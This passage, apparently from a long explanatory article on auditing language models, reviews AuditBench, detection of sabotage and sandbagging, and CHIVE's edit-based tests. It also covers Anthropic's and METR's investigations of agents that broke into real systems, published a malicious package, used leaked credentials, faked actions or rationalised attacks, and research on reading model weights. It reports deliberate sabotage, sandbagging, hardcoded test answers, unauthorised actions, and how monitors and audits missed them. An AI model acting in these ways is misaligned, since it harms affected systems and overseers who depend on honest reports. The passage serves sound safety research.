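| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, but some outside evaluators may be unable to use them, since Sheshadri and colleagues describe plain chat as roughly what most interfaces offer. Text completion in particular requires control over the raw text the model receives, which a developer would often have to grant specially.

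White-box tools helped only on the easiest group, the document-trained models that had been trained with supervised fine-tuning not to confess. The five white-box tools averaged 46.9% on this group, against 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference on transcript-trained models given the same fine-tuning, and they did three to four points worse than chat alone on models trained with KTO instead. The hardest group was the transcript-trained models with KTO, where no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points and nine of the twelve tools did worse.

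Internal evidence clearly helped the agent in one group of cases. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a specific law comes up. On the easiest version, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, because the output pointed it towards AI policy. Automated prefilling and automated text completion each led to 15 successes. The team had developed its tools on 12 models, including this one, all from the two groups trained by supervised fine-tuning not to confess. Some of the white-box tools' advantage on the easiest group might therefore come from tuning the tools on these models.

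Every target in AuditBench has a planted behaviour and the investigator is told to find it, so the benchmark also doesn't measure the false positive rate, which a real auditor would need to know. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a stock list of common faults, including flattery and agreeing with users who are wrong, would match some of the 14 behaviours without any investigation.

### The tool-to-agent gap

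Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. They ran each tool on a fixed set of prompts and had a language model judge whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the investigator's results. The team calls this the *tool-to-agent gap* and gives three causes for it.

One problem is that agents make too little use of a good tool. Investigators with the basic version of text completion didn't use it at all in two-thirds of their runs. They succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document-trained behaviours that automated text completion reliably found. Agents with prefilling often made the target begin its response with words it would probably have used anyway, which revealed nothing new.

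Noise is another cause. Under honesty steering, targets often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated them. The Petri summaries also distracted the agent, because most of Petri's standard scenarios concern sabotage and other high-stakes situations that few of the planted behaviours involve. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. The agent found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with Petri. The summaries did help it detect one behaviour that shows up over several turns, agreeing with users who are wrong, which it found in 41 runs, up from 17.

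The last cause is that an agent may see the right evidence without thinking of the right hypothesis. One target hardcodes the expected results when it can't solve a programming problem. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which is close to the answer. The agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoding. Agents could misread black-box evidence in the same way. Petri's summaries described a model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but agents attributed it to sycophancy.

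Automatic prompt generation largely solves the problem of underuse, since the agent no longer has to think of good inputs or call the tool repeatedly. The problem of missing hypotheses seems harder to fix. A judge who knows the planted behaviour can easily tell whether a clue points to it, but the investigator has to identify it among everything that might be wrong with a model.

All these results come from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small 2025 model far behind current ones. A stronger investigator would probably use its tools more and chase fewer false leads, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that careful packaging of the tools may matter less as agents improve. But the gap may not disappear. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Marks target, agents with more data still did worse because they searched in the wrong place.

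### New tools on the same models

Because AuditBench is public, other researchers have used it to test new methods. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of models and trained one small add-on that makes any of them describe what it has learned. AuditBench's investigator succeeded 59% of the time with this add-on, against 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool in the benchmark's figures at the time. The revised benchmark puts automated text completion at 58.0%, so the add-on's lead may be much smaller than it first looked.

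The adapter also produced a correct description at least some of the time for 50 of the 56 models. But it has a high false positive rate and tends to report behaviours from its own training set that the model doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues also tried it on the replicated Marks target. With the adapter, the model's answers disclosed 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without it, but never included the objective behind them.

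Model diffing gave more mixed results. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and keeps only the dominant direction of the difference. This gave large gains over earlier methods on document-trained AuditBench models and almost none on transcript-trained ones. A second method in the paper compares the two models' next-token probabilities to find words that are more likely under the fine-tuned model than the original, but that it would still rarely produce. This method did as well as the weight comparison, and it can use a reference model prompted to be safe in place of the original.

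In November 2026 Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tried a different kind of test, which measures how easily a model learns a suspected behaviour. The auditor trains a small share *p* of the model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of the behaviour, then trains all of them, and compares the results:

R = (score after training a share *p*) / (score after training everything)

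A model that already has the behaviour should reach a high R when only a few of its parameters are trained. To use invented numbers, a model that scores 6 out of 10 after limited training and 8 after full training has an R of 0.75, while a clean model that scores 1 and 8 has an R of about 0.13. Kane and colleagues found the same pattern in five pairs of small models that they built themselves. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish the model with the hidden behaviour from its clean partner, but training 5% of the parameters could.

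The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly when Kane and colleagues trained 10 to 20% of the add-on parameters. They used examples related to the planted behaviours rather than exact instances of them. For the model that is sceptical of AI regulation, for instance, they used answers that dismissed safety checks and called for rapid deployment. An auditor using this method doesn't need to know what triggers a behaviour, but does need to suspect roughly what the behaviour is. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

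The researchers chose the seven AuditBench models by preregistered criteria, according to how clearly each one showed its planted behaviour compared with the original Qwen3-14B. Researchers know which behaviour they meant to plant, but they still have to check that it is there. If a model hardly shows the behaviour, an auditor who misses it has perhaps not missed much.

### Saboteurs and models that hide ability

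In AuditBench, the auditor knows that the model has a hidden behaviour. A developer about to release a model doesn't know whether it has one, so the audit must also be able to recognise when a model has no hidden problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lightweight version of Anthropic's own audit on three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign ones. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all five correctly within two hours. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

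On its own, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit, and its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage. But this evidence was missing from its overall reports on the other two saboteurs, and those models' average scores looked no worse than the benign models' scores. The human found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. As in Bricken and colleagues' pooling results, the correct finding may appear in the output without reaching the conclusion.

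Treutlein and colleagues note that the two benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the agent's task harder than usual. The agent would have succeeded without help if the baseline had been a released model. The task was easy in other ways, because the saboteurs had no training in concealment and some of their sabotage was blatant, such as disabling a safety monitor they had been asked to repair. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch.

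The British government's AI Security Institute ran games on *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. To win under the rules in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditing team had to give every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every benign model at most 50%, and back each accusation with evidence that a referee found clear enough. The auditors did not meet this standard. Shenoy and colleagues report that ten detection methods, including prompting, probes and further training, failed to identify the sandbagging models reliably.

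Shenoy and colleagues later tried their introspection adapter on two of these models. Some form of sandbagging was claimed in 33.0% of the models' responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that do not sandbag. The difference is real, but the method produces too many false positives for an auditor to conclude from such claims that a model is sandbagging. The responses also failed to describe how either model was sandbagging.

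### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Researchers planted all of these faults, usually with brief extra training on one subject. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such training changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations. This may make the behaviour easier to find than one that develops gradually throughout training. In some fine-tuned models, comparing activations before and after the extra training, on the first few words of unrelated text, is enough to show what the training was about.

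Several successes in these games probably depended on such traces. Automated text completion samples the kind of plain text that the document-trained models had trained on, and it reached 86.6% on the easiest of them. User persona sampling exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers because the target wrote messages from users who said they worked there, much like those in its training conversations. In Bricken and colleagues' game, the sparse autoencoder helped when it had trained on the fake documents. A fault that arose by accident might have no such documents or conversations behind it. Backdoors written directly into the weights, as in the work of Zeng and colleagues, would leave different traces.

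Planting a behaviour can also make a model harder to audit in ways that may not be realistic. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which a second model, the student, learns from an AuditBench model and then answers questions about the hidden behaviour. Students of the KTO models confessed far less often than students of the models with supervised fine-tuning. Possibly the students pick up the habit of concealment faster than they pick up knowledge of the behaviour. The paper tentatively favours another explanation, that the KTO models have much less insight into their own behaviour. A model that can't report a habit because it doesn't know about it is a poor stand-in for one that knowingly hides a goal.

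Many of the AuditBench models built by Sheshadri and colleagues confessed to their planted behaviours before being trained not to, which suggests that the models had some knowledge of those behaviours at that stage. But *Did you lie?* (2026), which surveys models of this kind, notes that AuditBench's makers verified only that the models show the behaviour strongly enough. It argues that none of the open-weight models it surveyed comes with enough evidence about what the model believes to be used for testing lie detectors.

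The researchers who build these games mostly accept the objection and try to limit how much it matters. Bricken and colleagues concede that artificial behaviours may be unrepresentative, but argue that without a planted behaviour there is no ground truth to measure an auditor against. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues chose to replicate the Marks target partly because real models are known to exploit reward-model biases, which contributes to sycophancy. AuditBench plants behaviours in several ways because nobody knows which way best resembles the faults of future models. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing a tool on several kinds of planted behaviour and distrusting one that works on only a single kind, a standard their own white-box tools do not meet.

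Shenoy and colleagues tested this more directly. Their adapter is normally used to find behaviours that a model acquired after the adapter was trained. For this test, they put two AuditBench behaviours into the starting model before training the adapter, making them part of the model's ordinary character. Correct reports fell from 22–26% of responses to 8–10%. The method still worked, since the rate without an adapter was zero. A fault that developed over the whole of training, rather than being planted, might be even harder to detect.

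The objection weakens the evidence from successes more than the evidence from failures. If planting a behaviour leaves extra traces, a tool that finds the behaviour may be detecting those traces, so its score is weak evidence that it would find natural faults. A tool that misses the behaviour despite the traces would probably also miss an equally subtle natural one. The poor results of white-box tools on the KTO models are therefore fairly good evidence against those tools as Claude Haiku 4.5 used them, unless training the models not to confess made them harder to interpret than models with natural faults. Tests on unplanted behaviour can help settle this. In one such test by Anthropic, agents with tools for reading activations did no better than an agent that saw only the transcript.

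## Audits and tests on behaviour that nobody planted

The test used CHIVE, an automated pipeline that picks out odd behaviour in ordinary chatbot conversations and runs experiments to find what triggers it. The true cause of a behaviour that nobody planted is unknown, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, judge an explanation by its predictions. For example, if a detail in the prompt causes a model's mistake, changing that detail should make the mistake go away.

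### Predicting the effect of an edit

CHIVE has four steps:

1. *Sample.* The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots, 30 times each.
2. *Screen.* A second model reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that appears in at least 30% of them.
3. *Investigate.* An agent edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It repeats this with different edits, usually 10 to 15 times.
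4. *Verify.* A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Google's open-weight model Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script. The script contains a function that takes two numbers, "max" and "min", picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1, and adds min. When max is 10 and min is 2, the results run from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers.

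The agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else. Gemma then made the error in 1 of 30 answers. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" did not. Gemma was apparently going by the names instead of doing the arithmetic. The effect of an edit is the change in how often the behaviour occurs:

Δ = P(behaviour | edited prompt) − P(behaviour | original prompt)

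For the renaming, Δ is 1/30 − 26/30, a drop of 83 percentage points.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such results into yes-or-no questions. Each describes a behaviour, its original rate and an edit, and asks whether the edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. The right answer is yes if the measured change was at least 50 points and no if it was at most 15. They left out the cases in between because a rate measured from 30 responses is only a rough estimate. When a behaviour occurs about half the time, chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such samples by about 13 points. The "no" questions are plausible too, because they come from ideas that the investigating agent had thought worth testing.

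A new agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, then read the conversation and estimated the probability that the answer was yes. Other versions of this agent could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target's activations. The tool was an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (which describes activations in words) or a sparse autoencoder. All three had helped investigators in auditing games.

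None of the tools helped here. The measure was the chance that an agent gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, adding a tool changed this by between −0.012 and +0.004 across tools and settings, and no change was distinguishable from zero. The result was the same with a second target model and with agents built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

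The agents did use the tools' output. In the random-number case, the natural language autoencoder described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the agent see that the names were causing the behaviour. But in other cases the output was misleading or left out what mattered, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The tools nearly always described both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the agent could already see both in the conversation and needed the link between them. A judge model found that the natural language autoencoder's output stated this link explicitly for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

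This may explain why the same tools do better on planted behaviours, where the traces left by extra training often include a concept that is not in the prompt. In the Gemma case, the cause was in the prompt and looked ordinary.

The result does not cover every kind of internal access. The agents could read activations but not change them, because steering the model would have come close to running the experiment itself. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that the activations may not contain the link, in which case finding it would require the weights or a circuit. Nobody knows how high a perfect predictor could score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

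Asking the target model about itself may not get around the problem. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to answer the same questions about their own behaviour, and both improved a good deal. But when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on each other's behaviour, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The results therefore gave no sign that the models were using private knowledge of their own workings.

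### Descriptive and causal claims

A *descriptive* claim about a model's internals is about what its activations represent, such as a random number between min and max. A *causal* claim is about what would have happened if something had been different. In the example, the causal claim is that Gemma would have given the right range if the parameters had been named differently.

Developers often make descriptive claims in *system cards*, the reports they publish about new models. Karvonen and colleagues give two reasons why their negative result might not apply to the audits behind these claims. The first is that most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as coding slips or strange choices in a story. System cards tend to examine more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may have a clearer representation inside the model. Still, failure on simple cases that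 researchers can check gives little reason for confidence in harder cases that they can't check.

The other reason is that system cards often make claims about what a model believed, which can be worth knowing in itself. For example, one card concluded that a model knew its cleanup code was hiding misbehaviour. But such claims often also suggest that the belief affected what the model did. Another card reported that a model saw bypassing its permissions as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would have respected its permissions had it seen bypassing them as illegitimate, and reading its activations does not show this.

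Most system-card case studies also don't report what an investigator would have concluded from the transcript alone, so it is hard to tell how much the tools added. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on tool output as only suggestive. Three of the four researchers also helped develop the natural language autoencoder, so they had little reason to want this result.

People often defend such tools by saying that they supply ideas for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined this claim using four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used the natural language autoencoder to explain a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, then asked for five guesses at the cause, repeating this ten times with each model.

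| Behaviour | Cause found with the tool | Opus 4.1 had it in its first three guesses | Opus 4.5 had it in its first three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Training examples with translated prompts but untranslated answers | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignores a calculator's wrong result | The model had already worked out the answer itself | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | The model had a rhyme word in mind before starting the line | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
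| Keeps giving a wrong answer despite correct reasoning | The model had memorised a wrong answer in training | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so the wording may have hinted at them. Even so, the results suggest that finding a plausible explanation is often easier than working out which explanation is right, and the tools did not help with the harder task in CHIVE. The tools may still be useful for scanning many transcripts for odd behaviour that nobody has noticed yet.

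### Readings from real audits

The first case in the table comes from a real audit. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. The transcript showed the problem but not its source, and Anthropic credits the natural language autoencoder with helping its researchers find the training data that caused it. The researchers could check the tool's suggestion by looking for such data, although retraining the model without it would have been a stricter test.

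In another case, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the same tool indicated that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection. The model's actions alone might not have provided this evidence about its state of mind. The evidence does not show whether the model would have cheated if it had expected to be caught.

Anthropic's investigation of four security incidents, published in September 2026, uses the same tools as the system cards and gives much more detail. In each incident, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environment and left the connection open. In the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the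 model used one system's leaked credentials to enter a security company's database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out between actions, that its surroundings were a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this description and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. A transcript can therefore mislead an investigator who assumes that a model's written reasoning shows what it believes.

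Anthropic then looked for signs that the model had doubts it did not write down. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the natural language autoencoder's output contained a signal that the environment was real, although the surrounding text expressed no such doubt. Anthropic also used a second tool, which compares each activation with the average activation that comes before a given word. With it, Anthropic found that words like "probably" and "perhaps" were slightly more strongly represented when the model called the environment simulated (at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in a matched control). Anthropic considered these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

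Much of the stronger evidence came from text. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79% of it came from a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs, but something about the situation kept it from concluding that the system was real.

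The researchers also edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding evidence that the internet was real, and ran the model again from that point. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the test environment about as often as before, in roughly 45% of runs. Its stated belief in a simulation therefore seems to have had little effect on its actions. A message stating outright that the system was on the public internet did stop the model from publishing the package by the original route, but in 22% of runs it still looked for a simulated way to publish it.

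These experiments changed what the model read. None of the methods Anthropic describes changed the model's activations, so nobody has tested whether the hidden signal that the environment was real affected its behaviour.

A second incident involved an unreleased research model. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said it would not attack if it knew its target was real. In 210 of those, it carried on with the task anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated. The natural language autoencoder showed consistent signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. It showed no reliable signs of rationalisation in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, which makes it less likely that the signs in the 10 were merely false alarms.

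But 10 in 210 is a small share, and the signal may not reveal anything hidden. Anthropic notes that in similar readings from Mythos 5, a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may just describe what the model is writing. CHIVE exposed the same weakness. Asking the research model directly also gave a clearer result. When researchers suggested that its reasoning had been biased, it admitted this at least in part every time, though some of these admissions may have been agreement with a leading question.

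Anthropic says it trusts chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But it found that new monitors that read the chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. A tool that reads activations would be most useful in cases like this, if it were reliable.

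### What outside reviewers could check

Outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's own account of such evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from misaligned models was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

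Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour and is still unknown to the company. The report bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how Anthropic trained the current models, and the company's own alignment assessment. Anthropic rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of these grounds, so the stronger conclusion depends on the grounds being at least partly independent. Reviewers can judge that reasoning from a document, but they would need to run the model to check the alignment assessment, and they would need white-box access to check any readings of the model's activations.

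METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples left out of the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Reviewers have sometimes had access to more material. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and other materials for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March. In November METR published two studies of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning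 threshold. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. Greater access helped METR reach its own judgement, but the redactions prevent readers from checking much of the basis for it.

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought. METR lists no activations or weights among these sources, so the investigation shows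 what outsiders can learn from text but provides no evidence for or against searching inside the models.

There was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 of free API credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. The credits paid for experiments as well as reading, so the cost isn't directly comparable with the one or two dollars that a CHIVE investigation costs.

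The investigators did not fully trust the results. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One agent's description of a deceptive attempt to insert malicious code did not make clear that the attempt was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack, and METR noticed no clear lies from it but could not rule out that it had misled them. They checked what they could by hand, but had to accept much of the analysis without checking it.

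At least 7% of the transcripts contained actions the agents had faked, though the fakes METR found were small and easy to spot. METR still thinks a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

For a more thorough investigation, METR would want to run all the models involved and try to reproduce their behaviour, according to The Decoder. It would also want complete transcripts, staff interviews, and the ability to search the training data for similar incidents. None of this requires reading activations. Running the models would let investigators edit prompts and measure the effects, which is how CHIVE tests causes. In all these cases, the outsiders' access depended on what the company agreed to.

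### What real behaviour can show

Real incidents can reveal faults that nobody thought to plant. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as what it found in Mythos 5. It had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope. An auditing game would have covered this situation only if its designers had thought of it.

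Observation can also give some idea of how common a fault is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Nobody can say for certain how many incidents the larger search missed, unlike in an auditing game, where the organisers can count the misses.

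Games have a similar advantage when investigators disagree about causes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the British government's AI Security Institute. Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training explains this or the models could tell that they were being tested. In a game, the organisers could train one model to behave well and another to behave well only when it recognises a test, and see whether a tool can tell them apart.

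CHIVE has some of the advantages of both approaches, since it studies natural behaviour but measures the right answers by experiment. It works only when editing the prompt can remove the suspected cause. That is hard when the suspected cause is a model's unspoken awareness of being tested, because an edit that makes a test look more real usually changes other things too.

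## Experiments in which AI agents read and repair raw weights

Auditing games and CHIVE mostly depend on running the target model, so they can miss a behaviour that no test prompt brings out. An agent that reads the model's weights does not need such a prompt. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2 November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, could read the weights of small networks. The MIT researchers had Astra identify the networks' purpose, repair broken ones and write new ones from scratch, and they named the ability weight-space programming.

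The report describes eight experiments. A *forward pass* is one run of the network on a batch of inputs.

| Task | What Astra had to work with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game each of four networks plays | Weights as text | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape each of three image generators draws | Weights as text | 3 of 3 |
| Name the training language of three small text models and find the attention heads that copy earlier text | Middle-layer weights, Python | Language right in 6 of 6 attempts, copying heads all found |
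| Pick the more flattering of two language models | Weights and Python, later attention patterns too | 0 of 4 from weights, 3 of 3 with attention patterns |
| Fix a network that drives a car into a ramp | Weights as text, one reply | Success in all 1,024 test runs |
| Make a small language model better at maths | Python, up to 50 forward passes | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |
| Write networks that play three simple games | Rules and source code, one reply | On Breakout, 517 points against 25 for a trained network |
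| Write a network that plays Go | Python, up to 50 forward passes | Beat a trained network of equal size |

Some of these tests involved much more than reading weights, and every experiment on a language model allowed the use of Python. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) argues that what a model can do with the raw numbers should be considered separately from what it can do with code. He reports that the software developer Matthew Honnibal called the MIT report misleading for mixing the two.

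There were also few attempts. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that someone guessing between two models would be right all three times in one case out of eight. He credits the MIT team with releasing complete logs, which let others check and repeat the work within days.

### Reading the input layer

Each game network receives a 10 × 10 board through five channels, which the prompt labelled as the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. That makes 500 inputs, each connected to 32 units in the first layer. These connections account for 16,000 of the network's 17,253 weights.

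For a board cell *c* in channel *k*, one can measure how much the first layer depends on that input:

m(c, k) = √( Σⱼ w(c, k → j)² )

In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026), Goedecke computed the sum over the 32 units in three lines of Python and drew it as a heatmap. In Breakout, the agent channel shows a horizontal line at the bottom, where the paddle moves. In Pac-Man, the maze is visible. The pattern comes from training, because an input that is never active receives no gradient and its weights stay small. Astra had no code to run, so extracting the pattern from a list of numbers still took some skill, but a person with the heatmap could do the same.

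*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The team showed the four networks to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 three times each, and each model named the game correctly in all 12 of its runs. Both fell to chance when the team shuffled the weights within each matrix, so they were using the weights and not just guessing from what they knew about games. But shuffling also destroys the layout in the first layer, so this control can't show whether the models understood anything beyond that.

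The team trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the agent must walk to a mole and then stand still to hit it. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it incorrectly described the agent as collecting moles by stepping on them. An earlier version of the network used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six.

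In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the movement almost perfectly but never noticed that the ship was firing, and it called the game Frogger every time. The third game is a shooter in which "up" and "down" fire shots instead of moving the player. Astra worked this out in one run in three, by reasoning that the agent never left its row although the weights for "up" and "down" were strong.

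Goworek and colleagues conclude that reading a game network mostly means reading its input layer. The mechanics that Astra missed are the kind of behaviour an auditor would need to find. The outcome was similar when the same team had Astra audit poisoned language models from their weights alone. Astra sometimes picked out the poisoned model but never explained what the poison did.

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) is a replication that uses no board. Its networks play Atari games by reading the console's 128 bytes of memory, which have no spatial layout. Claude Opus 5.5 named the game in 14 of 20 attempts, possibly helped by published lists of which byte holds which object's position. It also recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained.

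When the weights gave no obvious clue, however, Claude tended to give whatever answer was most common. It said "English" in all 15 runs on small text models, although only one of the three models was trained on English. In 11 of 21 runs, it said that an image generator drew handwritten digits, when the correct answers were circles, squares and triangles. An auditor without an answer key couldn't easily tell these answers from correct ones.

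Kundu got a better result on flattery, with Claude identifying the flattering model from weights alone in six of six runs, where Astra had failed four times. But the two tests used different fine-tuned models, and Kundu also supplied the vocabulary and the embedding (the layer that turns words into vectors), so the results can't establish which agent reads weights better.

### Writing a network is closer to writing a program

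The Turing team also reproduced the result on writing networks. Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts. Astra also wrote separate networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of the game, and these averaged 515. Those versions exist nowhere else, so Astra was not recalling networks it had seen.

These networks look very different from trained ones. The MIT team's Breakout network has 20,486 weights, but only 815 are non-zero. Those 815 make units behave like on/off switches that work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there. Two AI agents translated Astra's Breakout network back into Python without running it, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. This is good evidence that agents can read networks built as programs, but it doesn't show that they can read trained ones.

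Handwritten digits are harder because nobody can write down simple rules for recognising them. Astra wrote three digit classifiers without seeing any images, and they averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and ordinary training gives 96.7%.

### The repair that stopped a model looping

The MIT report's best-known result concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open-weight language model with about 800 million weights. It scored 7.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run the model on practice problems. It found that Qwen often repeated itself until it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra traced the repetition to one direction that the MLP blocks of two layers wrote into the activations, and subtracted that direction from 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Qwen's MATH-500 score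 rose to 48.1%, and its scores on easier maths problems and on following instructions also improved.

The edit mainly stopped the repetition. The share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33%. Maier notes, and the MIT team acknowledge, that this removed an obstacle without adding mathematical ability. Qwen's documentation warns about such loops. In its default setting, with the long "thinking" mode off, the unedited model already scores 44–52%, according to an independent re-run cited in Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). Google's Gemma 3 270M rarely loops, and Astra's edits raised its score only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

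The results may also partly reflect luck, because the MIT team ran Astra only once for each budget of forward passes. With 25 passes instead of 50, the edited model reached only 14.1%.

Kundu's replication suggests that luck was not the main factor. Claude Opus 5.5 raised Qwen's score from 6.7% to between 51% and 58%, depending on the budget, but it used a different edit, at the model's output. The edit made the choice of each next token more random and changed how likely the model was to write "Wait" or end its reasoning. The extra randomness alone raised the score to about 21–22%, roughly a third of the gain, and a user can normally add that randomness by changing a setting.

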